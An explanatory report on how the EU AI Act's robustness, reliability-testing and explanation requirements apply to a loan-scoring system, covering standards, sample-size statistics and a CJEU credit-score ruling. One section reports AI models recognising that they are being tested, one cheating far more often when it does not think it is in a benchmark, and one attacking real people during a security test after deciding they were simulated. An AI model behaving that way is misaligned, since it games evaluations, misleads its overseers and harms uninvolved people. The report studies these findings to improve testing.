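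The proposed solution is to write standards in layers. Horizontal standards would set the terms and general principles. Standards for each domain would list the changes that systems in that domain are likely to face, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain an online repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, to which providers could add methods and experiences. The standard for lending might list recessions, changes in interest rates and missing income data, so that a company could not test only for typing errors.

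The domain layer is the more convincing part. The repository would depend on the same standards bodies that have missed their deadlines for the AI Act, and providers would have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. Contributions would be for information only, which would limit the damage but also make them less useful as a source of rules. Tamponi and colleagues mention a similar catalogue run by the OECD and say it is out of date.

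### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series can prove

The most detailed guidance on testing robustness is a three-part international series. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), numbered TR 24029-1, is an overview. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft, dated 8 December 2025. All three parts are about neural networks, so a company whose model consists of decision trees would have to adapt them.

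The overview divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones and recommends combining them. Its example of a badly written goal is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. Almost any network would meet that goal for some inputs and fail it for others.

Statistical methods compare performance on ordinary data with performance on changed data. In symbols, the drop is

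Δ = P(ordinary data) − P(changed data)

where P is the chosen performance measure. The system passes if Δ is smaller than a threshold. For model A in the new region, Δ is 92 − 88 = 4 points. The draft of part 3 requires the organisation to set the threshold "ahead of the assessment", to justify it, and to test likely changes both separately and in meaningful combinations. It gives no number.

The timing rule is weaker than it looks, because the draft lets an organisation that set no threshold at the beginning of a project set one during development, in the light of the model's baseline performance. The loan company could therefore run informal trials, see a drop of about four points, set a tolerance of five and then begin the official assessment. It would have to justify the tolerance, but companies can usually produce a justification.

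Another statistical method measures stability. A tester could swap neighbouring letters in the employer's name on 2,000 loan applications. If 30 decisions change, the failure rate is 1.5%. This test is particularly useful for lenders because it doesn't require knowing whether the applicants would have repaid, but it cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong.

Statistical tests can find failures and estimate how common they are, but they cannot rule them out. According to the overview, testers are unlikely to try enough different inputs to guarantee anything about performance. A measured drop of four points is only an estimate if the test set is small.

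Formal methods use mathematical proof. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a catalogue entry for a possible European version of part 2, describes its subject as how to "select, apply and manage" such methods. A typical property to prove is stability within a radius:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is one application written as a list of numbers, f(x) is the model's decision, and x′ is an altered version of the application. The distance between the two versions is ‖x′ − x‖, and the radius ε is the largest distance that the guarantee covers. If the radius allows a declared income of €30,000 to vary by €500, the proof covers every income from €29,500 to €30,500, including amounts that testers would not think to try.

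This guarantee is strong but narrow, because it covers one applicant and the decision may be wrong throughout the radius. It also cannot hold for everyone in a population with a continuous range of incomes and debts. A model that approves some people and refuses others must have a boundary between them, and a tiny change is enough to reverse the decision for the applicants closest to it. A requirement for guaranteed stability therefore has to state both the radius and the share of applicants who must have the guarantee, because a company left to choose either one could make it easy to satisfy.

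A proof of stability also does not protect the lender in every recession, because the same income and debts may carry a higher risk of default than they did a year earlier. The model then gives the same application the same answer as before, even though that answer is now wrong.

Proofs are also hard to obtain. Some programs search for an exact answer and become impractical for large networks. Others enclose the possible inputs in simple shapes, such as boxes, and calculate which outputs could result. These are fast but approximate, so they may fail to prove stability that exists. AESIA explains that a proof that ignores how computers round numbers may not hold for the software that customers run. The agency also warns that formal methods may not work on tables that mix numbers, categories and text, as loan applications usually do.

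The two approaches can be combined to measure robustness to adversarial inputs. Under the draft of part 3, a tester fixes the largest allowed change, runs an attack program to search for the most damaging change within that limit, and reports the share of inputs that the model then gets wrong. A weak attack program makes the model look robust, so the reported share is a lower bound. Suppose an attack changes the decision on 60 of 1,000 applications, and a formal method proves that 850 of the 1,000 are stable within the same limit. Some attacker could then change between 60 and 150 decisions, and a company that published only the 60 would be reporting the most favourable figure consistent with its evidence.

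Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarking and expert judgement. They can uncover problems that nobody thought to include in a dataset, such as loan officers who type monthly income in the box for annual income. ISO/IEC warn that the results may not be reproducible, because they include subjective assessments. A successful trial in one branch is some reason to expect success in another, but it does not prove that the system will work in a branch with different staff and customers.

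Some methods in the draft cannot support a pass or fail decision. ISO/IEC recommend two families of measures only for comparing models. One is based on how well the data separates into classes, and the other on the curvature of the model's outputs. Their results would help the company choose the more robust of two models, but would not establish that either was robust enough.

### Spain's robustness guide

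AESIA's non-binding guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out compliance under official supervision. The agency revised the guide on 10 December 2025 and promised to update it again once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness, but that number is now assigned to the draft on transparency. DIN still lists that draft under the old title.

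Its method has six steps and closely follows the 2021 ISO/IEC overview: set goals and measures, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. The provider chooses the measures and thresholds. The documentation must state the minimum acceptable values, and if the provider cannot guarantee them, the system needs a way to alert a human operator or shut down. That goes further than Article 15, because a deployer can compare the system's performance with a written minimum.

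Under both documents, a provider that misses its target returns to an earlier step, where it may add or modify measures. This is reasonable because a failure sometimes reveals that the test was badly designed. But a provider could keep changing the measures until the system passed. An assessor who saw only the final round would not know this had happened, so the records of failed rounds matter as much as the record of the successful one.

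The guide's examples are more specific. In one, the provider of a system that helps police identify false reports of crimes takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and studies how the classifications change. The guide specifies how many words to change but not how many classifications may change. It describes dismissing a true report as the more serious mistake but sets no separate limit for it. Random substitution is also a crude test, because replacing a word like "stolen" may change the report's meaning, and a good system should respond to that.

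The same example includes a supposedly formal method, in which the provider builds a function from word frequencies and compares its predictions with those of the AI system. ISO/IEC defines a formal method as one that proves a property across a whole domain, but this procedure only compares two sets of predictions on some reports. In the guide's other example, a system for promoting employees, the provider concludes that no suitable formal method exists and combines statistical and empirical methods. That approach seems more realistic for the loan company.

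### Whether a horizontal standard should set thresholds

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may not be able to prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls instead for general requirements ensuring that the provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues go further and argue that uniform thresholds cannot work, because uses vary and setting thresholds involves value judgements.

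A single accuracy threshold wouldn't suit all systems, or even all lending. Suppose a standard required 90% accuracy. In a market where 95% of applicants repay, a lender could pass without a model by approving everybody. In the original example, where 80% repay, model A would fail after its accuracy dropped to 88%, even though it would still make 8,000 fewer mistakes than approving everybody.

But a standard can restrict the provider's choices without setting a number. It could require the provider to:

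- fix the measure and the tolerance before anyone sees results from the model
- compare the system with a simple alternative, such as approving everybody or keeping the current procedure
- report each kind of mistake separately when one outcome is much rarer than the other
- keep the results of failed tests

The drafters could write these rules without knowing anything about lending. The rules would also help meet the Commission's criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The JRC brief similarly calls for standards to spell out the criteria for choosing between measures and thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards can be both this general and this clear. They point out that the standardisation request calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, and specifications for particular uses where relevant.

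For now, the loan company probably won't get a number from Europe's standards committees. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the project, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". The narrower standards that Portail Qualité listed as under development in July 2026 apply to types of task, such as computer vision, language processing and classification. The one on classification, ISO/IEC 4213, is the closest to loan scoring, but it covers how to measure performance.

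Procedural rules would still not limit how many good applicants a lender may refuse. If the Commission cited a standard containing only such rules, a company that followed them would benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority that thought model B refused too many people would then have to show that the model's accuracy was not "appropriate", with no agreed figure to compare it with. A financial regulator would have a better claim to set that figure than the company or a standards committee, but Article 15 does not require one to.

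## How much testing it takes to show reliability

Even if a regulator set a limit for the loan-scoring system, the company would still have to show that the system met it. A tester can try only so many applications, and a bad system sometimes passes a short test by luck.

Suppose the limit applies to a rare fault: the software may use the wrong person's credit history for fewer than one application in 1,000. If a system has this fault with probability p on each application, and the applications are independent of each other, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is

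(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants this chance to be at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that the failure probability p is at most 0.001 with confidence C = 95% takes 2,995 applications without a failure. When p is small, the number needed at 95% confidence is approximately three divided by p.

The 95% means that a system that fails once in 1,000 applications, or more often, would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. A system that fails once in 2,000 applications, and so is twice as good as it has to be, would still pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system could fail no more than about once in 28,000 applications.

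A test plan can allow for a failure, but it then needs more applications. With one failure allowed, the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

and the total rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. With two failures allowed, it is about 6,300. The tester has to choose the plan before starting. Someone who plans for 2,995 applications, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,740 has given the system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 applications would get through this procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

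### Targets from functional safety and aviation

A lender could probably run 3,000 tests, but some industries have much stricter targets. Functional safety engineering covers equipment that people rely on to prevent harm, such as the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For equipment that acts only when needed, the SIL 4 band runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives only the stricter end of that band, and also gives the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

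| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 (looser end of SIL 4) | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 (stricter end of SIL 4) | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |
| 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

All the figures are for 95% confidence. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342 years without a catastrophic error.

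In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight. They calculated that testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be too few for a confident estimate.

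They also considered whether engineers could save time by recording how much less often a program fails after each bug fix and extrapolating the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

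The exception is a system that gets new inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so testing it faster than real time is difficult. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. Loan scoring is closer to the monthly case. A computer can score 300,000 old applications quickly, and software can check whether each credit history belongs to the right person. But if the requirement concerns wrong predictions, the company has to wait years to find out who repaid.

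### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

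That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison would also change during the test. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

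Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Human drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that the same fleet matches that rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving. A larger fleet would also shorten the test. With 2,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take about seven and a half months, but a company would normally have that many cars on the road only after launching its service, so the public would be taking part in the test.

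### What engineers do instead

When engineers cannot measure a system's failure rate, they look for other reasons to trust it. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing aircraft computers so that formal mathematical methods can be applied to them, with few enough interacting parts that engineers can model how failures combine. Aviation standards also assign assurance levels, which require stricter development of the components whose failure would do the most harm. A large neural network is poorly suited to Johnson and Butler's approach because it has a huge number of interacting parts and usually no complete specification to prove it against.

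Using several systems as backups for each other helps less than it seems to. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they will fail together only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that programs written by separate teams may not fail independently, and that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. This argument seems at least as strong for two AI models trained on much of the same data.

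For cars, Kalra and Paddock suggest simulation, accelerated tests, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. They accept that some uncertainty will remain. Simulated miles are also only as informative as the simulator. If it leaves out black ice, for example, the simulation can't test how the cars handle it.

### What the formula assumes

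The formula is valid only if the tests are independent, the test conditions match those of use, and the system stays the same. These assumptions were already doubtful for ordinary software, and learned models give more reasons to doubt them.

Suppose a tester has 300 real loan applications and makes ten slightly different versions of each. If the model handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so these 3,000 tests provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ measures how similar their results are. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide as much evidence as about 545 independent ones. If the model passed every test, the results would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly one in 180, compared with one in 1,000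 if all the tests were independent.

The mix of test cases also matters. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applicants are self-employed, a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 5% for self-employed people. If the lender then moves into a region where they make up 30% of applicants, the system could fail for more than 1% of all applicants there without contradicting the test result.

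A language model may also have seen the test questions, or discussions of them, in its training data. If it has memorised the answers to 2,000 of 3,000 benchmark questions, only the other 1,000 are good evidence of how it will handle new ones, and a perfect score supports an upper limit of about one failure in 330. Developers often cannot tell which questions the model has seen. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variations each time, partly because agents can also look up the answers to a fixed set online.

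The last assumption, that the system stays the same, fails whenever somebody changes it. If the loan company retrains its model every month, it strictly has a new system every month and must start counting again from zero. Some of the old evidence may still be relevant, but the formula cannot determine how much. The company may not control when its system changes, because a product built on another firm's model can change when that firm updates the model. Butler and Finelli also assume a constant probability of failure in their calculations, and note that more testing would be necessary if it varied.

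### Models that notice the test

Some recent models can recognise that they are being tested, which is another reason test conditions may differ from those of use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

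Suppose a tester gave such a model 3,000 tasks and saw no failures. The model would have considered whether it was in a test in about 2,880 of them. In the worst case, those runs provide no evidence of how it behaves when it isn't considering this. That would leave 120 useful runs, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 40 rather than one in 1,000. This is pessimistic, since a model can consider whether it is in a test and still behave normally. But a model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so even the 120 runs might not all count.

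How far the worst case applies depends on whether noticing a test changes what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, treats this as a separate question and criticizes Anthropic for not answering it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but it gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

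Experiments so far have had mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The tests may have made these models' behaviour look worse than it was in real use.

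peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When a line at the start of the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the same difference appeared elsewhere, a test that the model recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

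A tester who doesn't know the direction of the effect cannot simply add a safety margin, but failures are still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief is weaker evidence.

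A conventional credit-scoring model cannot detect when it is being tested. Detection would become an issue if the lender used a general-purpose model as an agent, for example to collect an applicant's documents, ask for missing payslips and write a recommendation. Developers of such models increasingly supplement tests with evidence from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour.

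### Agents and long tasks

An agent also has more opportunities to fail, because it may take dozens of steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the loan agent would get through about 60% of applications without a mistake. To reach 95%, it could fail at only about one step in 1,000.

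Real failures are rarely independent. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, the effective success rate per step is 99.5% and the rate for the whole task rises to 78%. Failures may also cluster. In an extreme case, the agent might fail at every step of 1% of applications, perhaps those with handwritten documents, and never fail on the rest. The average success rate would then be 99% both for steps and for whole tasks. It is therefore safer to test whole tasks than to multiply the success rates of their steps. If the agent completes 59 whole tasks without a failure, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 95%. Showing a rate above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 tasks without a failure.

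An agent may also succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever the software allowed. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

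For each task, their measure of outcome consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is averaged over all the tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that succeeded by the toss of a coin would score 0.2 on average with five runs, so a company should not treat a score slightly above zero as a sign of consistency.

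Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability here combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

To test robustness, the researchers gave each task in five wordings, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Surprisingly, most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. For a lender, that could mean an applicant's result depends on whether the form asks the agent to "assess" or "review" the application.

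These findings come from only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each. They are more useful for comparing models than for certifying one. If an agent completes a task five times out of five, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The airline benchmark also shows how hard it is to get correct answers to test against. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the agents' confidence look more justified, since some agents had been marked wrong when they were confident and correct.

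They recommend requiring more reliability as people check less of the work. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a loan officer who reads every recommendation. If its recommendations take effect automatically, each failure affects an applicant.

### Sample sizes in AI standards

None of the AI standards and drafts discussed so far appears to set a confidence level or a minimum number of tests, not even the ISO/IEC 24029-3 draft on statistical methods. The unfinished European standards on accuracy and robustness could still do so.

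Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, suggests a reason for the omission. Writing about software in general at a British defence laboratory, he argued that engineers can quantify reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. He warned that where quantification is possible, a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Engineers can often quantify reliability for loan scoring.

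A standard could require companies to report the number of tests, the number of failures and the confidence level without setting a limit for every industry. The confidence level greatly affects how many tests are needed. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for components. At that level, the company could stop looking for the credit-history fault after 693 applications without a failure, rather than 2,995.

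The tolerances for accuracy have the same gap. Suppose the company allows a five-point drop from 92%, so the model must be at least 87% accurate in the new region. If the model gets 88% right on 1,000 applications there, it meets the minimum in the test, but at 95% confidence its true accuracy could be as low as 86.3%. The company would need the same result on about 2,900 applications to rule out a true accuracy below 87%. A standard that states only the tolerance lets the company decide whether 1,000 applications are enough.

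## What an interpretability requirement asks for

Tests can show that the loan-scoring system is right for 92% of applicants without showing why it gave any of them a particular score. The AI Act has three provisions on understanding a system, though people often treat them as a single demand for "explainable AI". Article 13 requires information about the system, Article 14(4) requires help with interpreting its output, and Article 86 gives some people a right to reasons for a decision about them. The European Commission's online guide to the Act gives the wording after the July 2026 amendments on its pages *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*.

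### Information, interpretation and reasons

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system "sufficiently transparent" for a deployer such as the lender to understand what the scores mean and use them properly. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks, the hardware it needs and its expected lifetime. A provider could write most of this without knowing how its model reaches a score. Only a few entries deal with explanation. Two of them, on what the system can do to help explain its output and on information that helps deployers interpret that output, are required only "where applicable".

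An auditor can easily check whether the instructions contain an accuracy figure. The instructions must also be "comprehensible to deployers", but the Act does not require the provider to test them on loan officers.

Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, such as the loan officer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of the tendency to trust it automatically, and overrule it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output using, for example, the available interpretation tools. An officer who takes a score of 444 to mean a 44.4% chance of repayment has not interpreted it correctly, and one sentence in the instructions could prevent that mistake. Whether explanations help officers catch the system's mistakes is an empirical question.

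Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on AI systems for any use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These elements may differ from the main factors in the model's calculation. If a loan officer refused an application because a payslip looked forged, the lender should say so, even though the payslip was never an input to the model.

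Article 86 may already apply. Its starting date before the Digital Omnibus was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's summary *Digital Omnibus AI* links the postponed dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Section 1 contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

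### What a developer, a loan officer and an applicant would need

Suppose the model is a simple scorecard. Every applicant starts with 400 points, gains 2 for each €1,000 of yearly income, loses 3 for each €1,000 of existing debt and gains 10 for each year of credit history. The lender's cut-off is 460. Someone who earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and has two years of credit history scores

400 + 60 − 36 + 20 = 444

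and the officer refuses the loan. Three people might now want an explanation, and useful ones could read as follows:

- **The provider's developer:** "The import script records a missing credit history as zero years. An applicant with three years of history loses 30 points if the record is missing."
- **The loan officer:** "About 15 in 100 past applicants with scores near 444 defaulted. Scores are less dependable for people with under three years of credit history, and they take no account of savings."
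- **The refused applicant:** "A loan officer refused your application after seeing a computer-generated score of 444. We require 460. Your debts of €12,000 lowered the score, and a two-year credit history added little to it. With €6,000 less debt, and everything else the same, you would have scored 462."

The applicant could do nothing with the note about the import script, and the developer could not find the fault from the applicant's letter.

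| Who needs the explanation | Which text applies | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Article 11, which requires technical documentation | The provider, mainly for the authorities |
| Loan officer | Articles 13 and 14(4) | The provider, through the lender |
| Refused applicant | Article 86, unless another EU law gives the same right | The lender |

No article requires anyone to write the developer's note. The provider has its own reasons to find faults, but a developer who builds on another firm's model may depend on that firm for information. Article 25 requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give the developer.

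The applicant is in a more awkward position because the lender owes her an explanation of a system that someone else built. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the provider and deployer to meet their obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is not in that section. On a literal reading, a provider could therefore comply with Article 13 and still sell a system that leaves the lender unable to explain its refusals. A large bank can insist on an explanation feature in the contract, but a small lender may have to accept the product without one.

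### Whether the Act requires explainable models

Commentators disagree about whether documentation alone can satisfy Articles 13 and 14. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* that the Act relies on documentation and human oversight rather than banning opaque models or requiring explanation techniques, which still had technical limitations.

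The wording gives them some support. "Sufficiently", "appropriate" and "where applicable" would be odd words in a ban, and most of Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain. People can also interpret an output without knowing what caused it. They read thermometers correctly without knowing how they work, and an officer who knows the default rate for scores near 444 has interpreted the score in a useful sense.

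On the opposing reading, the words "designed and developed" in Article 13(1) apply to the system itself, while paragraph 2 covers the instructions, so a good manual for an uninterpretable system might satisfy only paragraph 2. The instructions must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, which suggests that legislators expected such measures to exist. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13, but presents them as a way to comply, not as a legal requirement. Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Act before its final adoption, and the 2021 proposal contained neither the entry on a system's capacity to explain its output nor the right in Article 86.

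The Act almost certainly does not require every high-risk system to explain its outputs, since "where applicable" allows for systems that cannot. But how much transparency is sufficient must depend on what the deployer has to do with the output. A loan officer must be able to disregard a score, so she needs some way to notice when it is wrong. If the software has used another person's credit history, knowing the average default rate for a score of 444 will not help her notice. A list of the main factors behind the score might, because it could mention debts that are not on the application form. Documentation alone is therefore probably not enough for credit scoring. This is only a reading of the text, and until a court rules or the Commission cites a standard, the provider makes the first judgement about what is sufficient.

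### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest ruling on what an explanation must convey in a data protection case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

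An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She needed it to state her views and contest the decision. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A complicated calculation also does not excuse a company from explaining its decision. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person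 how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

The letter to the refused loan applicant does this when it mentions €6,000 less debt. But an extra €8,000 of income would also have taken her to 460, and two more years of credit history would have taken her to 464. All three statements are true, and the judgment does not settle which one the lender should choose. If she wants to reapply, the statement about debt is probably the most useful, because she can pay some of her debt off. If a clerk typed her income wrongly, the statement about income would tell her more.

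The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must allow the person to check that the company based its decision on it. The Court of Justice did not include this in its answer. CK can check her personal data through the general right of access, but the ruling gives her no way to check for herself the agency's account of how it used them. An explanation could therefore be easy to understand but describe the model inaccurately.

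The Court held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access to information if it would reveal a business secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that particular case and can order full or partial disclosure.

Even short explanations create this conflict. The loan applicant can work out from the letter that €6,000 of debt lowers the score by 18 points, or 3 points per €1,000. A few dozen customers who compared letters could probably reconstruct the whole scorecard. Letters based on a more complicated model would reveal less, which gives lenders a slightly perverse incentive to use one.

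#### Which right the applicant would use

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant could therefore rely on the GDPR if the branch's officers simply follow the score, but might need Article 86 if the officers exercise real judgement. Applicants usually cannot tell which of these their branch does.

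Consumer credit law may make this matter less. The new Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, lets consumers demand a "clear and comprehensible explanation" from the creditor whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This right covers both branches. Member states must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

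Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, so it may add little in consumer lending. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, similarly argues in an essay that Article 86 remains secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more for job applicants, who have no equivalent of the credit directive.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reads Article 86 more broadly. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Court's reasoning also applies to the AI Act, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and an explanation is only useful if people can act on it. BEUC wants explanations to help consumers spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to an authority. It also wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked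 and to give reasons whenever they refuse to explain.

The argument from purpose is good, but its conclusion goes somewhat beyond the text. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a lender may know very little about how the provider prepared the training data. The GDPR also gives people a right to contest automated decisions, which was central to the Court's reasoning. Under the AI Act, BEUC has to rely on the right to lodge a complaint, which is a weaker basis for demanding a detailed explanation.

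### What the standards contain

A lender that wants help with this can turn to four standards, two of which companies are unlikely to fail. The 2025 specification on explainability, TS 6254, describes methods and gives guidance on when to use them. It groups them into analysing the system's errors, interpreting a finished model, building the model from readable parts, and designing the system or its task so that it produces reasons as it works. It also distinguishes "global" explanations of how a model generally works from "local" explanations of one prediction. The public sample stops early in the chapter on what different people want from explanations, but the stated scope is guidance, so a company cannot really fail it.

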